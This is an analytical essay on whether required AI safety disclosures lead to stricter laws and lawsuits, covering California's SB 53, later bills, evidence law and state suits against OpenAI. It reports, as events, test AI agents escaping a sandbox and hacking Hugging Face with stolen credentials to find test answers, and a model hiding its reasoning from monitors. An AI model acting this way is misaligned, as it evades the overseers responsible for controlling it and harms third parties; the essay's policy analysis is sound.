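# Regulatory and Liability Creep: How Required AI Safety Information Can Lead to Stricter Rules and Lawsuits

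## What the concern is and how it can be tested

A government worried about a new technology can begin with a disclosure mandate, a law that makes companies publish their safety plans, report accidents or keep records but still lets them decide how safe to be. A substantive rule goes further and requires or forbids conduct, for example by setting a safety standard, ordering an outside audit or limiting what a company may build. The best-known American disclosure mandate for artificial intelligence is California's SB 53 of 2025. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), it protects whistleblowers, requires the reporting of certain safety incidents and requires large developers to publish frameworks on how they plan to mitigate catastrophic risks.

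Critics doubt that laws requiring AI companies to disclose safety information will stay as light-touch as supporters often say they are. Regulatory creep happens when lawmakers see in the disclosed information a reason to go beyond disclosure and add substantive rules. Liability creep is the use of required safety information to sue or penalise the company that supplied it. If the critics are right, the full burden of a disclosure law includes the later rules, lawsuits and penalties it leads to, and the people who write safety reports have a reason to put less in them.

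### From OpenAI's system cards to Congress and the courts

OpenAI publishes system cards for its major models, which describe each model's capabilities, test results and safeguards. The GPT-5 card, published on 7 August 2025, also included results for an older model, GPT-4o. According to PPC Land's *Parents sue OpenAI over teen's ChatGPT-assisted death*, GPT-4o identified self-harm content in 100% of single-prompt tests, but in 73.5% of tests with several turns of dialogue, which are closer to how people use a chatbot.

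Nineteen days later, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. Their 16-year-old son, Adam, had died by suicide in April after months of conversations with ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-4o. According to *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Hendrix, 2025), the parents cited the GPT-5 card as evidence that OpenAI had "evaluated the model's safety almost entirely through isolated, one-off prompts", although it had designed the model for long conversations. SB 53 had not yet passed, and OpenAI had published the figures voluntarily.

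The case reached a legislative hearing within three weeks, but the card did not come up there. In his *Written Testimony* (2025) to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 September, Matthew Raine relied on press reports that OpenAI had squeezed months of safety testing into one week, and on public remarks by its chief executive, Sam Altman. Two days later, Senator Josh Hawley demanded documents from Altman on the risks ChatGPT poses to children and teenagers (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Probed Over Risks to Teen Safety After Senate Testimony*, 2025).

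A year later OpenAI's own safety findings did reach Congress. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 3 September, has a long chapter on monitorability, or how well an overseer can follow a model's reasoning and catch misbehaviour. Six days after the launch, Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Altman that OpenAI had disclosed its new model to be "less monitorable" and prone to conceal its thinking when it was aware of a monitor. He took this as one more reason for mandatory independent audits, which a bill of his would require, and attached seven demands for information. By then SB 53 applied, so OpenAI had less freedom to stay silent about its models' risks than in August 2025. But the letter opens with a July incident in which AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Senators of both parties were questioning OpenAI about the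 breach, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). The monitorability disclosure gave Blumenthal a further argument when Congress was already alarmed.

### Whether later rules are a fault or the purpose

Opponents of SB 53 made the slippery-slope argument before it passed. The bill asked for less than the one Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed the year before, but AI companies still opposed it "as the first step down an onerous slippery slope", according to the Semafor article *How California’s AI safety proposal could pose more risks* (Albergotti, 2025). OpenAI warned lawmakers against creating the "CEQA of AI innovation", a reference to California's 1970 environmental review law. In Albergotti's account, CEQA looked like a simple requirement but led to long legal battles over almost anything the state tried to build. OpenAI's comparison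 is a claim about creep because it predicts how a modest law will grow. An analyst for Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, objected that the bill "penalizes the absence of paperwork, not tangible harm". This objection concerns the bill as written, under which a company could pay a penalty even if nobody had been harmed. Its truth doesn't depend on what legislators do next, so it isn't a claim about creep.

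The people who designed California's approach agree with part of the prediction. After the veto, Newsom's expert working group set out principles for a replacement in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). The group argued that the evidence on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, was too thin for confident rule-making, and recommended "evidence-generating policy" to inform later policy. They wrote that reports of harmful incidents would let existing agencies act on the risks that came to light, and that a review of those agencies' powers could find gaps where the state might need new authority. In *Trust but Verify*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Ziosi and twelve co-authors (2026) described SB 53 as "a critical first step" that "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". The two reports share several authors,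 including Scott Singer and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, so they hardly count as independent confirmation of each other.

Opponents and designers of SB 53 therefore both call it a first step. They disagree partly over values. Someone who thinks governments know too little about frontier AI to regulate it well would consider a disclosure law a failure if it never led to further rules, unless the disclosures showed that none were needed. A developer that accepted disclosure on the understanding that nothing more would be required will see any further rule as a breach of that understanding.

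Some developers have supported disclosure rules while also asking for stricter ones. Anthropic (2025), the maker of the Claude models, endorsed SB 53 because it relied on disclosure "rather than the prescriptive technical mandates" of the vetoed bill. In the same announcement, it said developers should have to give more detail about their tests and mitigations, and regulators should be able to update the rules as the technology changes. Thirteen months later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) described a company proposal that would let the government block the release of a model that imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's position also shifted, and by September 2026 it said it was pushing for mandatory national safety requirements, according to Business Standard's *US senators call for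 AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026).

An opponent of SB 53 could cite this sequence as an example of creep, since a disclosure law in 2025 was followed by a proposed power to block models in 2026. The order of events does not show that the first law led to the proposal, because AI systems also became far more capable in between and the Hugging Face attack happened. Judging what role the disclosure law played requires a theory of how one law leads to another.

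### How one law can make the next one likelier

The fullest account is *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* by the legal scholar Eugene Volokh (2003), which defines a slippery slope broadly as any situation in which decision A, which you might find appealing, materially raises the probability that other people will bring about decision B, which you oppose. Someone who wants B would see the same chain of events as progress. The common reply that a sensible line separates A from B does not rule out a slippery slope under this definition, because other voters, legislators and judges may draw the line elsewhere once A is law. This is true even when the line is easy to draw, as it is between publishing a safety plan and submitting to an audit.

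One of Volokh's mechanisms works through cost. For example, 100 voters might consider a proposal to put police cameras on street lamps. Twenty oppose any cameras. Another 20 want cameras only if the police soon erase the tapes and use no face recognition. The remaining 60 want the full system, with archives and face recognition. Because cameras are expensive, 30% of each group that wants them would vote no. A vote on the full system would then fail, with 42 in favour, but a vote on the limited cameras would pass with 56, made up of those 42 and 14 of the moderates. Once the cameras are paid for, the objection about price disappears, and a proposal to add archives and face recognition passes with 60. The 14 moderates who voted for the limited cameras have helped bring about the full system, which they like least, even though no one has changed their mind about surveillance.

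Information can have the same effect as the cameras. In Volokh's main example, a register of gun owners makes confiscation cheaper because the police would know which houses to search. The register may also remove a legal obstacle, since a listed weapon might give a judge probable cause to issue a search warrant. Officials who have run a small programme also know how to run a large one. Similarly, an AI disclosure law puts in place much of what a safety standard would need. Legislators must define which developers it covers, an agency must hire people who can read incident reports, and the published frameworks give anyone drafting a standard existing practices to copy. Ziosi et al. make a similar but hopeful observation that California's early decisions on which companies to cover, how detailed the frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports will shape how the state manages these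 risks for years.

A law can also lead to stricter rules by changing attitudes. Most people have no time to study drug policy, so they treat the ban on a drug as some evidence that the drug is dangerous. Volokh conjectures that a law shifts opinion in this way most readily where people lack firm views and the subject seems to call for experts, which was a fairly good description of frontier AI in 2025. Laws can influence judges in the same way. Volokh recalls that in *Moragne v. States Marine Lines* the Supreme Court shaped maritime law by drawing on many state and federal statutes that allowed wrongful death claims, although those statutes did not by their terms govern maritime law. A court might likewise treat a disclosure law as the legislature's judgement that catastrophic AI risk is foreseeable and apply that judgement in a private lawsuit, in which case regulatory and liability creep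 would reinforce each other.

A law can also shift political power. If gun registration is a nuisance, fewer people buy guns, and the bloc that votes against confiscation shrinks. Disclosure laws could shift the balance among AI companies differently. Anthropic said that SB 53 would formalise what it and other leading developers already did and would create "a level playing field". A company that already discloses safety information has little to lose, and perhaps something to gain, when the law requires its rivals to do the same. This may weaken the industry's opposition to the next bill.

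Volokh adds that poor compliance with a law can lead to stricter enforcement. Some people would prefer to have no law, but would rather see a law enforced than ignored. If developers answer a disclosure mandate with vague or empty documents, a legislator who never much wanted AI regulation may still vote for audits so that the existing law has some effect.

Disclosure can also lead to stricter rules directly, by showing that AI is more dangerous than people had believed. A company reports a failure that is worse or more frequent than lawmakers had assumed, and they respond to it. Bommasani and colleagues had this route in mind, and Blumenthal's argument from the monitorability findings follows it too. The other mechanisms do not require any such discovery, which matters when judging a particular case. Cheaper enforcement or a shift in voting blocs can push a law further than its original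 supporters would defend on the evidence, whereas a response to a newly discovered hazard at least starts with a reason to act.

Volokh's theory shows only that slippage is possible. He notes that slippery slopes are unlikely where voters are fully rational, well informed and always prefer the option nearest their own position, and he accepts that this picture is often a sensible first approximation. England, New York City and Australia all registered guns before they confiscated some, but he concedes that nobody can be sure the registers helped to cause the confiscation. He also points out that a majority may think policy A is good and still reject it for fear that it will lead to B, a problem he calls the slippery slope inefficiency. His remedy is to make B less likely through constitutional limits or up-front assurances, so that moderates can safely support A. In AI policy, the comparable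 assurances would be a clause that bars further state rules or a legal shield for the reports.

### What a safety document does in a lawsuit

Most suits over dangerous products or practices in the United States include a claim of negligence. The injured person must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care against a harm it could foresee, and that this failure caused the injury. A company's safety documents can help prove such a claim in several ways. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which California Attorney General Rob Bonta filed against OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack, has examples of each. Bonta's claims are so far only allegations.

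A document can help prove notice, meaning that the company knew or should have known of the danger. Bonta argues that the attack was foreseeable, pointing out that OpenAI has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. The document's date also matters. The GPT-5 card appeared four months after Adam Raine's death, so it cannot by itself show what OpenAI knew while he was alive, and at most suggests what better tests would have revealed.

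Safety documents also give courts a convenient standard for judging what a reasonable company would have done, though they are usually one piece of evidence among several. Bonta alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". An ambitious safety plan can therefore expose a company to more liability than a modest one.

The document may also be false, and consumer-protection law punishes misleading statements even when the underlying conduct was not negligent. Bonta contends that OpenAI's assurances about monitoring and secure test environments misled the public. A disclosure mandate increases the risk of such claims because a company can no longer avoid them by saying nothing. But candour can also protect a developer, since it is harder to accuse a company of hiding a weakness it has openly described, and a clear warning to users can itself be a defence.

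Finally, an opponent can learn from a safety document what to ask for. In discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit when each side can make the other hand over documents, a lawyer who has read a system card knows which tests exist and can demand the raw results, the drafts and the related emails. Investigators work in the same way. Blumenthal asked how OpenAI had assessed two named technical features of GPT-6 Astra, and when the company's safety committee had learned of the breaches. The answers can be more damaging than anything already published. Bonta had served subpoenas on OpenAI and complains that the replies were thin, but he writes that the company admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

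American evidence law has long recognised that lawsuits can discourage safety work, and it offers a partial remedy. *Rule 407. Subsequent Remedial Measures* (Federal Rules of Evidence, 2010) applies when a defendant takes a step that would have made an earlier injury less likely. The plaintiff may not use that step to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. The drafters' notes give two reasons. The first is that a repair is not an admission of fault. As a Victorian judge put it, the world "gets wiser as it gets older", and this does not prove that it was foolish before. The second, which the drafters found more persuasive, is that the law should not deter people from making things safer.

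In its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI reported that a 3 October update to ChatGPT had cut undesired responses to people in distress by 65 to 80%. Under the federal rule, the family of someone who died in April 2025 could not use that update to prove that OpenAI had been negligent. The family could use it for other purposes, such as contradicting a witness or, if OpenAI disputed the point, showing that better safeguards had been feasible. According to the drafters' notes, the rule covers only steps taken after the injury, so it would not stop a person harmed in November 2025 from using the October update to prove negligence.

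The larger gap for disclosure mandates is that Rule 407 covers only measures, such as repairs, so it does not bar a jury from seeing a risk assessment written before anyone was hurt. The rule does not define "measure," so judges can differ over borderline cases. It also does not stop a plaintiff from obtaining a document in discovery or a senator from quoting it. State law varies. California's version, section 1151 of its Evidence Code, governs in the state courts where both the Raines and Bonta sued. *Rule 407. Subsequent Remedial Measures; Notification of Defect*, in the Texas Rules of Evidence, by contrast lets a buyer use a manufacturer's written notice of a defect to prove the defect. Some other industries have separate statutes that keep safety reports out of court.

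### Four questions for every case

A stricter rule may follow a disclosure law, or a lawsuit may quote a safety report, without being an example of creep. Four questions identify the cases that support the critics.

1. Did a law require the information, did the company volunteer it, or did an investigator obtain it by subpoena?
2. Did lawmakers, regulators or plaintiffs use it?
3. Would the rule or the lawsuit have come without it?
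4. Did what people learned justify the later step?

A lawsuit can be attributed to a disclosure mandate only to the extent that it relies on information the mandate brought out. On 12 November 2026, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in California. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) uses both required and voluntary information. It cites a registration statement that Anthropic had filed two days earlier, as securities law requires of a company preparing to sell shares to the public. In that statement, Anthropic warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The complaint also relies on a remark Altman made in 2015, an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive of a roughly 25% chance that AI goes "really, really badly", and a paper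 from Google DeepMind. No law required any of these, and most of the complaint would remain without the registration statement.

Legislators and lawyers cite what they rely on, so it is usually easy to show that they used a disclosure, but much harder to show that it made a difference. The Raines' case rests mainly on their son's chat logs, and they would very probably have sued had OpenAI never published the GPT-5 card, though the card gave them a more specific charge about testing. Blumenthal already had an audit bill when he read of the monitorability findings. Comparisons provide better evidence, such as a neighbouring state that passed the same rule without a mandate, or a lawsuit that began before the report existed. Another test is whether the facts would have surfaced some other way. The victim of a break-in can report it, and OpenAI learned of the July attack from Hugging Face, but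 a low score on an internal test leaves no victim to report it.

The last question requires a judgement, and people who agree on every fact may answer it differently. The answer still depends partly on facts, namely whether the information revealed a danger that the later rule or lawsuit addresses, and whether the burden is in some proportion to that danger. If the information did reveal such a danger, the disclosure law has done what Bommasani and colleagues hoped for, even if the company that filed the report dislikes the result. The critics' case is strongest when a law forced the company to disclose the information, the later rule or lawsuit depended on it, and the information did little to justify that rule or lawsuit.

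## California's path from a transparency law to proposed safety standards

In a little over fourteen months, California went from SB 53, a law under which AI developers mostly describe their own safety work, to bills that would place state-assigned evaluators inside the largest companies and limit the computing power they use for research. Opponents of SB 53 had predicted something like this. But the legislature had already voted for several of the stricter rules in 2024, before SB 53 existed, and the events that revived them in 2026 became public mostly through means other than the disclosures SB 53 requires.

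### The stricter bill came first

SB 1047, written by state senator Scott Wiener, would have imposed safety duties on developers of models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, a rough proxy for capability, and cost over $100 million. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to keep such a model from causing or enabling mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) also lists safety testing, annual third-party audits and the ability to shut a model down promptly among the bill's requirements. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident. If a violation caused harm, the attorney general could have sued for up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model.

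Both chambers passed SB 1047, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and so "could give the public a false sense of security", according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The objection applies about as well to SB 53, which he signed on 29 September 2025 with the same threshold of 10^26 operations. Some supporters of SB 1047 thought its demands were mild. The blogger Mowshowitz, in *Guide to SB 1047*, called it "by far the best light-touch bill we are ever going to get".

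Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, became weaker in the legislature. A draft from the summer of 2025 would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030, but the final law only requires them to explain how they use third parties. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), which had earlier approved the bill 10–0, described later changes as a response to opposition. Winshell (2025) likewise reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that the bill lost safety and liability provisions after the tech industry lobbied against it.

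OpenAI had also asked California to treat a company as compliant if it signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or made a safety agreement with a federal agency, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. Lawmakers granted a small part of this by allowing the state to let developers follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead of its own, if the federal rule is about as strict or stricter.

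### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Most of its duties fall on large frontier developers, companies that have trained a model above the threshold and, together with their affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. The law addresses catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in property damage. The harm must result from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

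A large frontier developer must:

- publish its framework for managing catastrophic risks, review it at least once a year, and explain any material change within 30 days;
- publish a transparency report with each new model, summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own internal use of its models, every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule;
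- report a critical safety incident to that office within 15 days of discovering it, and alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and publish a shorter transparency report. Only large developers face the civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue to recover it.

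SB 53 goes beyond disclosure by requiring a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes. The state doesn't choose the commitments, but it can penalise a company for breaking them. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

One of the legislature's findings in SB 53 states that "additional legislation may be needed" for models that come from smaller companies or are behind the frontier, since these may one day pose catastrophic risks too. An opponent could quote this as an admission that more regulation was coming, but the finding concerns wider coverage and doesn't suggest heavier duties for OpenAI or Anthropic. Another finding, more important for liability, states that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to "the scale of the foreseeable risks".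 Those are the terms of negligence law, so a plaintiff could cite the finding in court. SB 53 also leaves existing legal remedies in place, so a developer who obeys it can still face a private lawsuit.

Ziosi and co-authors credit SB 53 with inspiring similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, which give companies more states to report to. New York's legislature, however, had already passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. That version would have forbidden the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December only after lawmakers agreed to bring it closer to California's law. In New York, SB 53 therefore seems to have given the governor a milder alternative to a stricter bill, the opposite of what its critics predicted.

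### An attack the law did not cover

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. According to KQED, it had turned off the filters that normally stop the models from carrying out cyberattacks and had confined them to a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only outside link was an internal service that fetched software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine through OpenAI's research network until they reached one with internet access. They inferred that Hugging Face might be storing the answers to their test and broke into its systems, partly with stolen credentials. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. It stopped the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, and OpenAI said some days later that its models were responsible.

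An unsupervised cyberattack by models that had evaded their developer's control is close to the conduct described in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. But developers have to report only critical safety incidents, which the legislature defined more narrowly. Most of the categories cover only incidents that have already caused serious harm. A developer must report a loss of control, or tampering with or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), only if someone dies or is injured as a result. It must also report harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, which means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage. Nothing reported about the Hugging Face attack suggests injuries or losses on that scale.

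One remaining category requires no injury. It covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Lawmakers exempted evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior", and KQED took the exemption to cover OpenAI's test. That reading is open to doubt because OpenAI had designed the test to elicit hacking, not the deception of OpenAI. If the exemption did not apply, the state would still have had to show that the models deceived the company and that the risk of catastrophe had materially grown. California officials said the attack fell below the reporting threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. But Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), a web page on her bill to amend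 SB 53, calls it "unclear" whether this or any other incident of the past year met the threshold.

People learned of the attack because the victim announced it and OpenAI then chose to explain its part, not because of California's reporting duty. OpenAI also volunteered that another unreleased model had escaped its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code. GovAI attributes public knowledge of the year's incidents to independent researchers, disclosures by AI firms, breached companies and government evaluators. OpenAI did notify EU authorities of the attack and said it had been in touch with law enforcement.

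KQED noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have publicly disclosed containment failures, and that silence from Google DeepMind, Meta and others did not prove they had none. This partly supports the critics' point about incentives, because the companies that disclosed failures drew the attention. But the disclosures were voluntary, and a reporting duty broad enough to cover such incidents would have removed the advantage of staying silent, at least for companies that complied.

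### From the attack to the December bills

In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law it had opposed. OpenAI's later policy paper, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, said the company's investigations of the attack and of other misaligned model activity showed why the whole industry needed stronger safety and cybersecurity standards. It recommended agreeing on safeguards now and "strengthening rules as capabilities evolve". OpenAI was now proposing that governments start with modest rules and add to them, although in 2025 it had warned that a modest law might grow.

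*California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that Newsom signed two laws on AI audits in early September. Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 sets up a system for certifying independent verification organisations, which assess AI models for safety risks. Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. As Moses points out, neither law requires developers to undergo audits. Under SB 813, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" liability if someone later sues.

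Judging by the dates, neither SB 53 nor the Hugging Face attack is likely to have prompted these bills. Lawmakers introduced them in February 2025, seven months before SB 53 was signed, and were promoting them together by mid-June 2026, according to Webster (2026), in *California lawmakers partner on pair of AI regulation bills*. The attack may still have made them easier to pass.

On 18 September, Newsom went further. In the Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26*, he set deadlines in 2027 for the agencies carrying out the audit laws and asked the state's Government Operations Agency to recommend, by 16 November, whether California should:

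- make large frontier developers host independent verification organisations in their labs for periodic audits;
- have outsiders verify the frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that developers must already file;
- require a "kill switch" for frontier models, with regular outside checks that it works;
- widen the definition of a critical safety incident to cover losses of control like those recently reported.

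Two of these proposals build directly on SB 53, which requires the filings they would verify and contains the definition they would widen. The other two resemble the audit and shutdown duties in the bill Newsom had vetoed. Newsom's reasons for acting included apparent attempts to make bioweapons with AI products, agents that had hacked other companies and sometimes gone undetected for months, calls from within the industry for stricter rules, and the federal government's failure to act. He praised SB 53 as a baseline but cited no framework, transparency report or incident report that a company had filed under it.

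The agency's recommendations went beyond his four questions. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the agency recommended mandatory baseline standards for all AI companies and independent testing during training, development and deployment. It wanted companies to have verified procedures for shutting down their models, and the state to be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It also recommended a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. When Newsom's office announced the recommendations on 18 November, it cited dozens of incidents in which models had escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms, as well as growing concern about companies' efforts to have AI build new AI. It did not attribute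 this evidence to filings under SB 53.

The filings could still have had some influence. The Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' incident reports and summaries of internal risks, advised the agency on its recommendations. Those documents are exempt from public records requests, so outsiders cannot tell whether they shaped the advice.

Lawmakers introduced AB 1 and SB 27 on 7 December, the first day of the new legislative session. The legislature could change or reject either bill. If one passes, it would go to Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, rather than to Newsom.

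Bauer-Kahan's AB 1 would rewrite SB 53 and rename it the AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act. According to Mowshowitz's *RTFB* (2026), it would lower the computing threshold for a frontier model tenfold, to 10^25 operations, and treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk. Companies that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development would face the heaviest duties, and the state would assign evaluators to work inside them. The table compares the bill with its two predecessors.

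| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | AB 1 (bill of December 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier threshold | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million | Over 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
| Main safety duty | Take reasonable care; release no model that poses an unreasonable risk | Follow the company's own published framework | Assess catastrophic risk before internal use and before release |
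| Outside scrutiny | Annual third-party audit | Company describes its use of third parties | State-assigned evaluators inside large developers |
| Shutdown | Company must be able to shut models down | No provision | State can issue emergency orders to contain an incident |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Within 24 hours, or one hour if lives are at imminent risk |

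AB 1 revives the provisions on outside scrutiny and shutdown that SB 53 left out, although embedded evaluators are more intrusive than an annual audit. Of the bill's changes, the lower threshold best fits the legislature's 2025 finding about models behind the frontier.

Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, is much more ambitious. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) describes two limits that would apply from 1 April 2027 to any developer that has trained a model using more than 10^25 operations and spent more than $1 billion on frontier research and development over the previous 12 months. The first would cap the share of its computing power that the developer may use for frontier research and development, including training, experiments and running AI agents. The second is a waiting period after the developer last changes a model's weights, during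 which it could test the model, sell access to it and use it for safety work, but could not use it to automate frontier research or improve its next models. The bill leaves both the percentage and the length of the wait blank.

From July 2027 the Office of Emergency Services could also slow AI progress in other ways or require a minimum share of computing power to go to safety. Companies would publish monthly reports on their models and on how they divide their computing power, but independent verification would not start until October 2028. Penalties could reach $1 million or an unspecified percentage of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is greater, for each violation and each day. Lifland and colleagues, who support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors, warn that developers could avoid the limits by doing research with models below 10^25 operations, and that April 2027 may be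 too late to matter.

Even that date would be hard to meet. California laws usually take effect the following January, Moses notes. An urgency clause is one way to act sooner, but it needs a two-thirds vote. Congress might also intervene, since a federal draft would override state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules*.

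### How much SB 53 contributed

Lawmakers introduced the December bills more than three weeks before the first state reports required by SB 53 were due. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised information about critical safety incidents each year, and the attorney general must summarise whistleblower reports. The Department of Technology's first advice on updating the law's definitions is due the same day. The office and the attorney general can pass individual reports to the legislature earlier, so lawmakers may have seen some. But in her public case for AB 1, Bauer-Kahan writes that much of what people know about recent losses of control comes from companies' voluntary reporting, and that public accountability can't depend on their willingness to share.

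The clearest political use of a document that SB 53 covers happened in Washington. Senator Blumenthal, who was arguing for a federal bill rather than California's, quoted the system card for GPT-6 Astra in a letter to OpenAI. A system card can serve as the transparency report that SB 53 requires, so this one may have been both a legal filing and a voluntary publication. Even if it was a filing, the law did not necessarily require everything in it. SB 53 requires summaries of catastrophic risk assessments, and OpenAI was publishing detailed cards before the law existed.

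Investigators also provided information. Attorney General Rob Bonta, who is suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, is a sponsor of both bills. White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that Bonta called for building on existing law as regulators find further risks through enforcement. The information his office has made public so far came largely from subpoenas and OpenAI's own statements. His staff are also monitoring compliance with SB 53, so the law's filings may matter more in later cases.

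Much of the pressure came from outside California's legal system. By October dozens of countries wanted mandatory AI audits, according to News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) cited six months of loss-of-control incidents and called for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. The central ideas in SB 27 also originated elsewhere. Lifland and colleagues had been writing since August about capping research computing and delaying internal use, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had discussed a similar waiting period. Becker said AI companies had told him how "terrified" they were of the risks.

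SB 53's larger contribution was to give lawmakers a statute to amend. By the time of the attack, California had legal definitions of a frontier developer and a catastrophic risk, an office that received incident reports and an attorney general with power to enforce the rules. In his order, Newsom asked whether to verify existing filings and widen an existing definition, and lawmakers introduced AB 1 only 80 days later. As with Volokh's street cameras, the first step made the next one easier. The law's narrow definition also helped. Because SB 53 required reports of some incidents but not this attack, legislators had a specific gap they could promise to close.

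These effects count as regulatory creep under Volokh's broad definition, but they give less support to the argument that companies should fear disclosing required information. Lawmakers drew on SB 53's structure and its failure to cover the attack, with little public sign that they used the contents of a required report. A company could not have prevented this by writing more guarded filings.

SB 1047 complicates even that limited finding. Both chambers voted for audits, shutdown powers and safety duties in 2024, so the demand for them can't have grown out of a disclosure law signed in 2025. Mowshowitz, who supports AB 1, describes it as bringing SB 53 "closer to what it should have been in the first place". Not everyone had accepted SB 53 as the settlement when it took effect. Less than three weeks later, on 20 January, the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), which reviews proposed ballot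 measures, was already examining a plan for an independent AI safety commission. If Newsom had vetoed SB 53 as well, the attack would still have happened, and legislators could have revived Wiener's earlier bill. A bill somewhat like AB 1 was therefore likely either way, though it might have taken longer to write.

The history explains SB 27 less well. SB 1047 had no cap on research computing and no waiting period, and Mowshowitz judges that a year earlier a bill like SB 27 would have been "well outside the Overton window", the range of ideas that politicians can safely support. He attributes the change to events. Faster AI progress and fear of recursive self-improvement explain it better than SB 53 does, because SB 53 had no comparable limits to extend.

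The new evidence also supports AB 1 more directly than SB 27. The Hugging Face attack happened during internal testing, OpenAI didn't recognise that its own models were responsible until days after the victim had stopped the attack, and it had no clear duty to report the attack. AB 1's wider incident definition, shorter deadlines and risk assessments before internal use address those facts. Embedded evaluators are a heavier burden, and the case for them depends on whether outsiders would have noticed what OpenAI missed. SB 27 relies more on a forecast that AI will soon accelerate its own development. The July attack shows that a developer can lose control of its models, but it doesn't show how much research a company should be allowed to do. The bill's cap and waiting period are also still blank, so nobody can yet weigh its burden against the danger.

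## State lawsuits against OpenAI in 2026

By mid-November 2026, at least ten American states had sued OpenAI. Florida sued in June, eight more states on 14 October and California on 16 November. All ten relied on general consumer-protection laws, and Florida and California added claims of public nuisance. If states can build such cases from advertisements, press reports, chat logs and subpoenas, they can sue a developer without a disclosure mandate, though a mandate may still give plaintiffs better evidence or a new claim.

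### California's two claims

California sued OpenAI's nonprofit parent and its main for-profit company over the Hugging Face attack. Attorney General Rob Bonta brought the case under the state's Unfair Competition Law and a state public nuisance statute.

The Unfair Competition Law prohibits business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent, and the state needs to prove only one of the three. A practice is unlawful if it breaks some other law. Unfairness is less clearly defined, and courts often weigh a practice's harm against its usefulness. To prove fraud, Bonta has to show that OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive the public, but not that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone or that a particular customer relied on what it said. He can also sue without an injured client, whereas a private plaintiff must have lost money or property.

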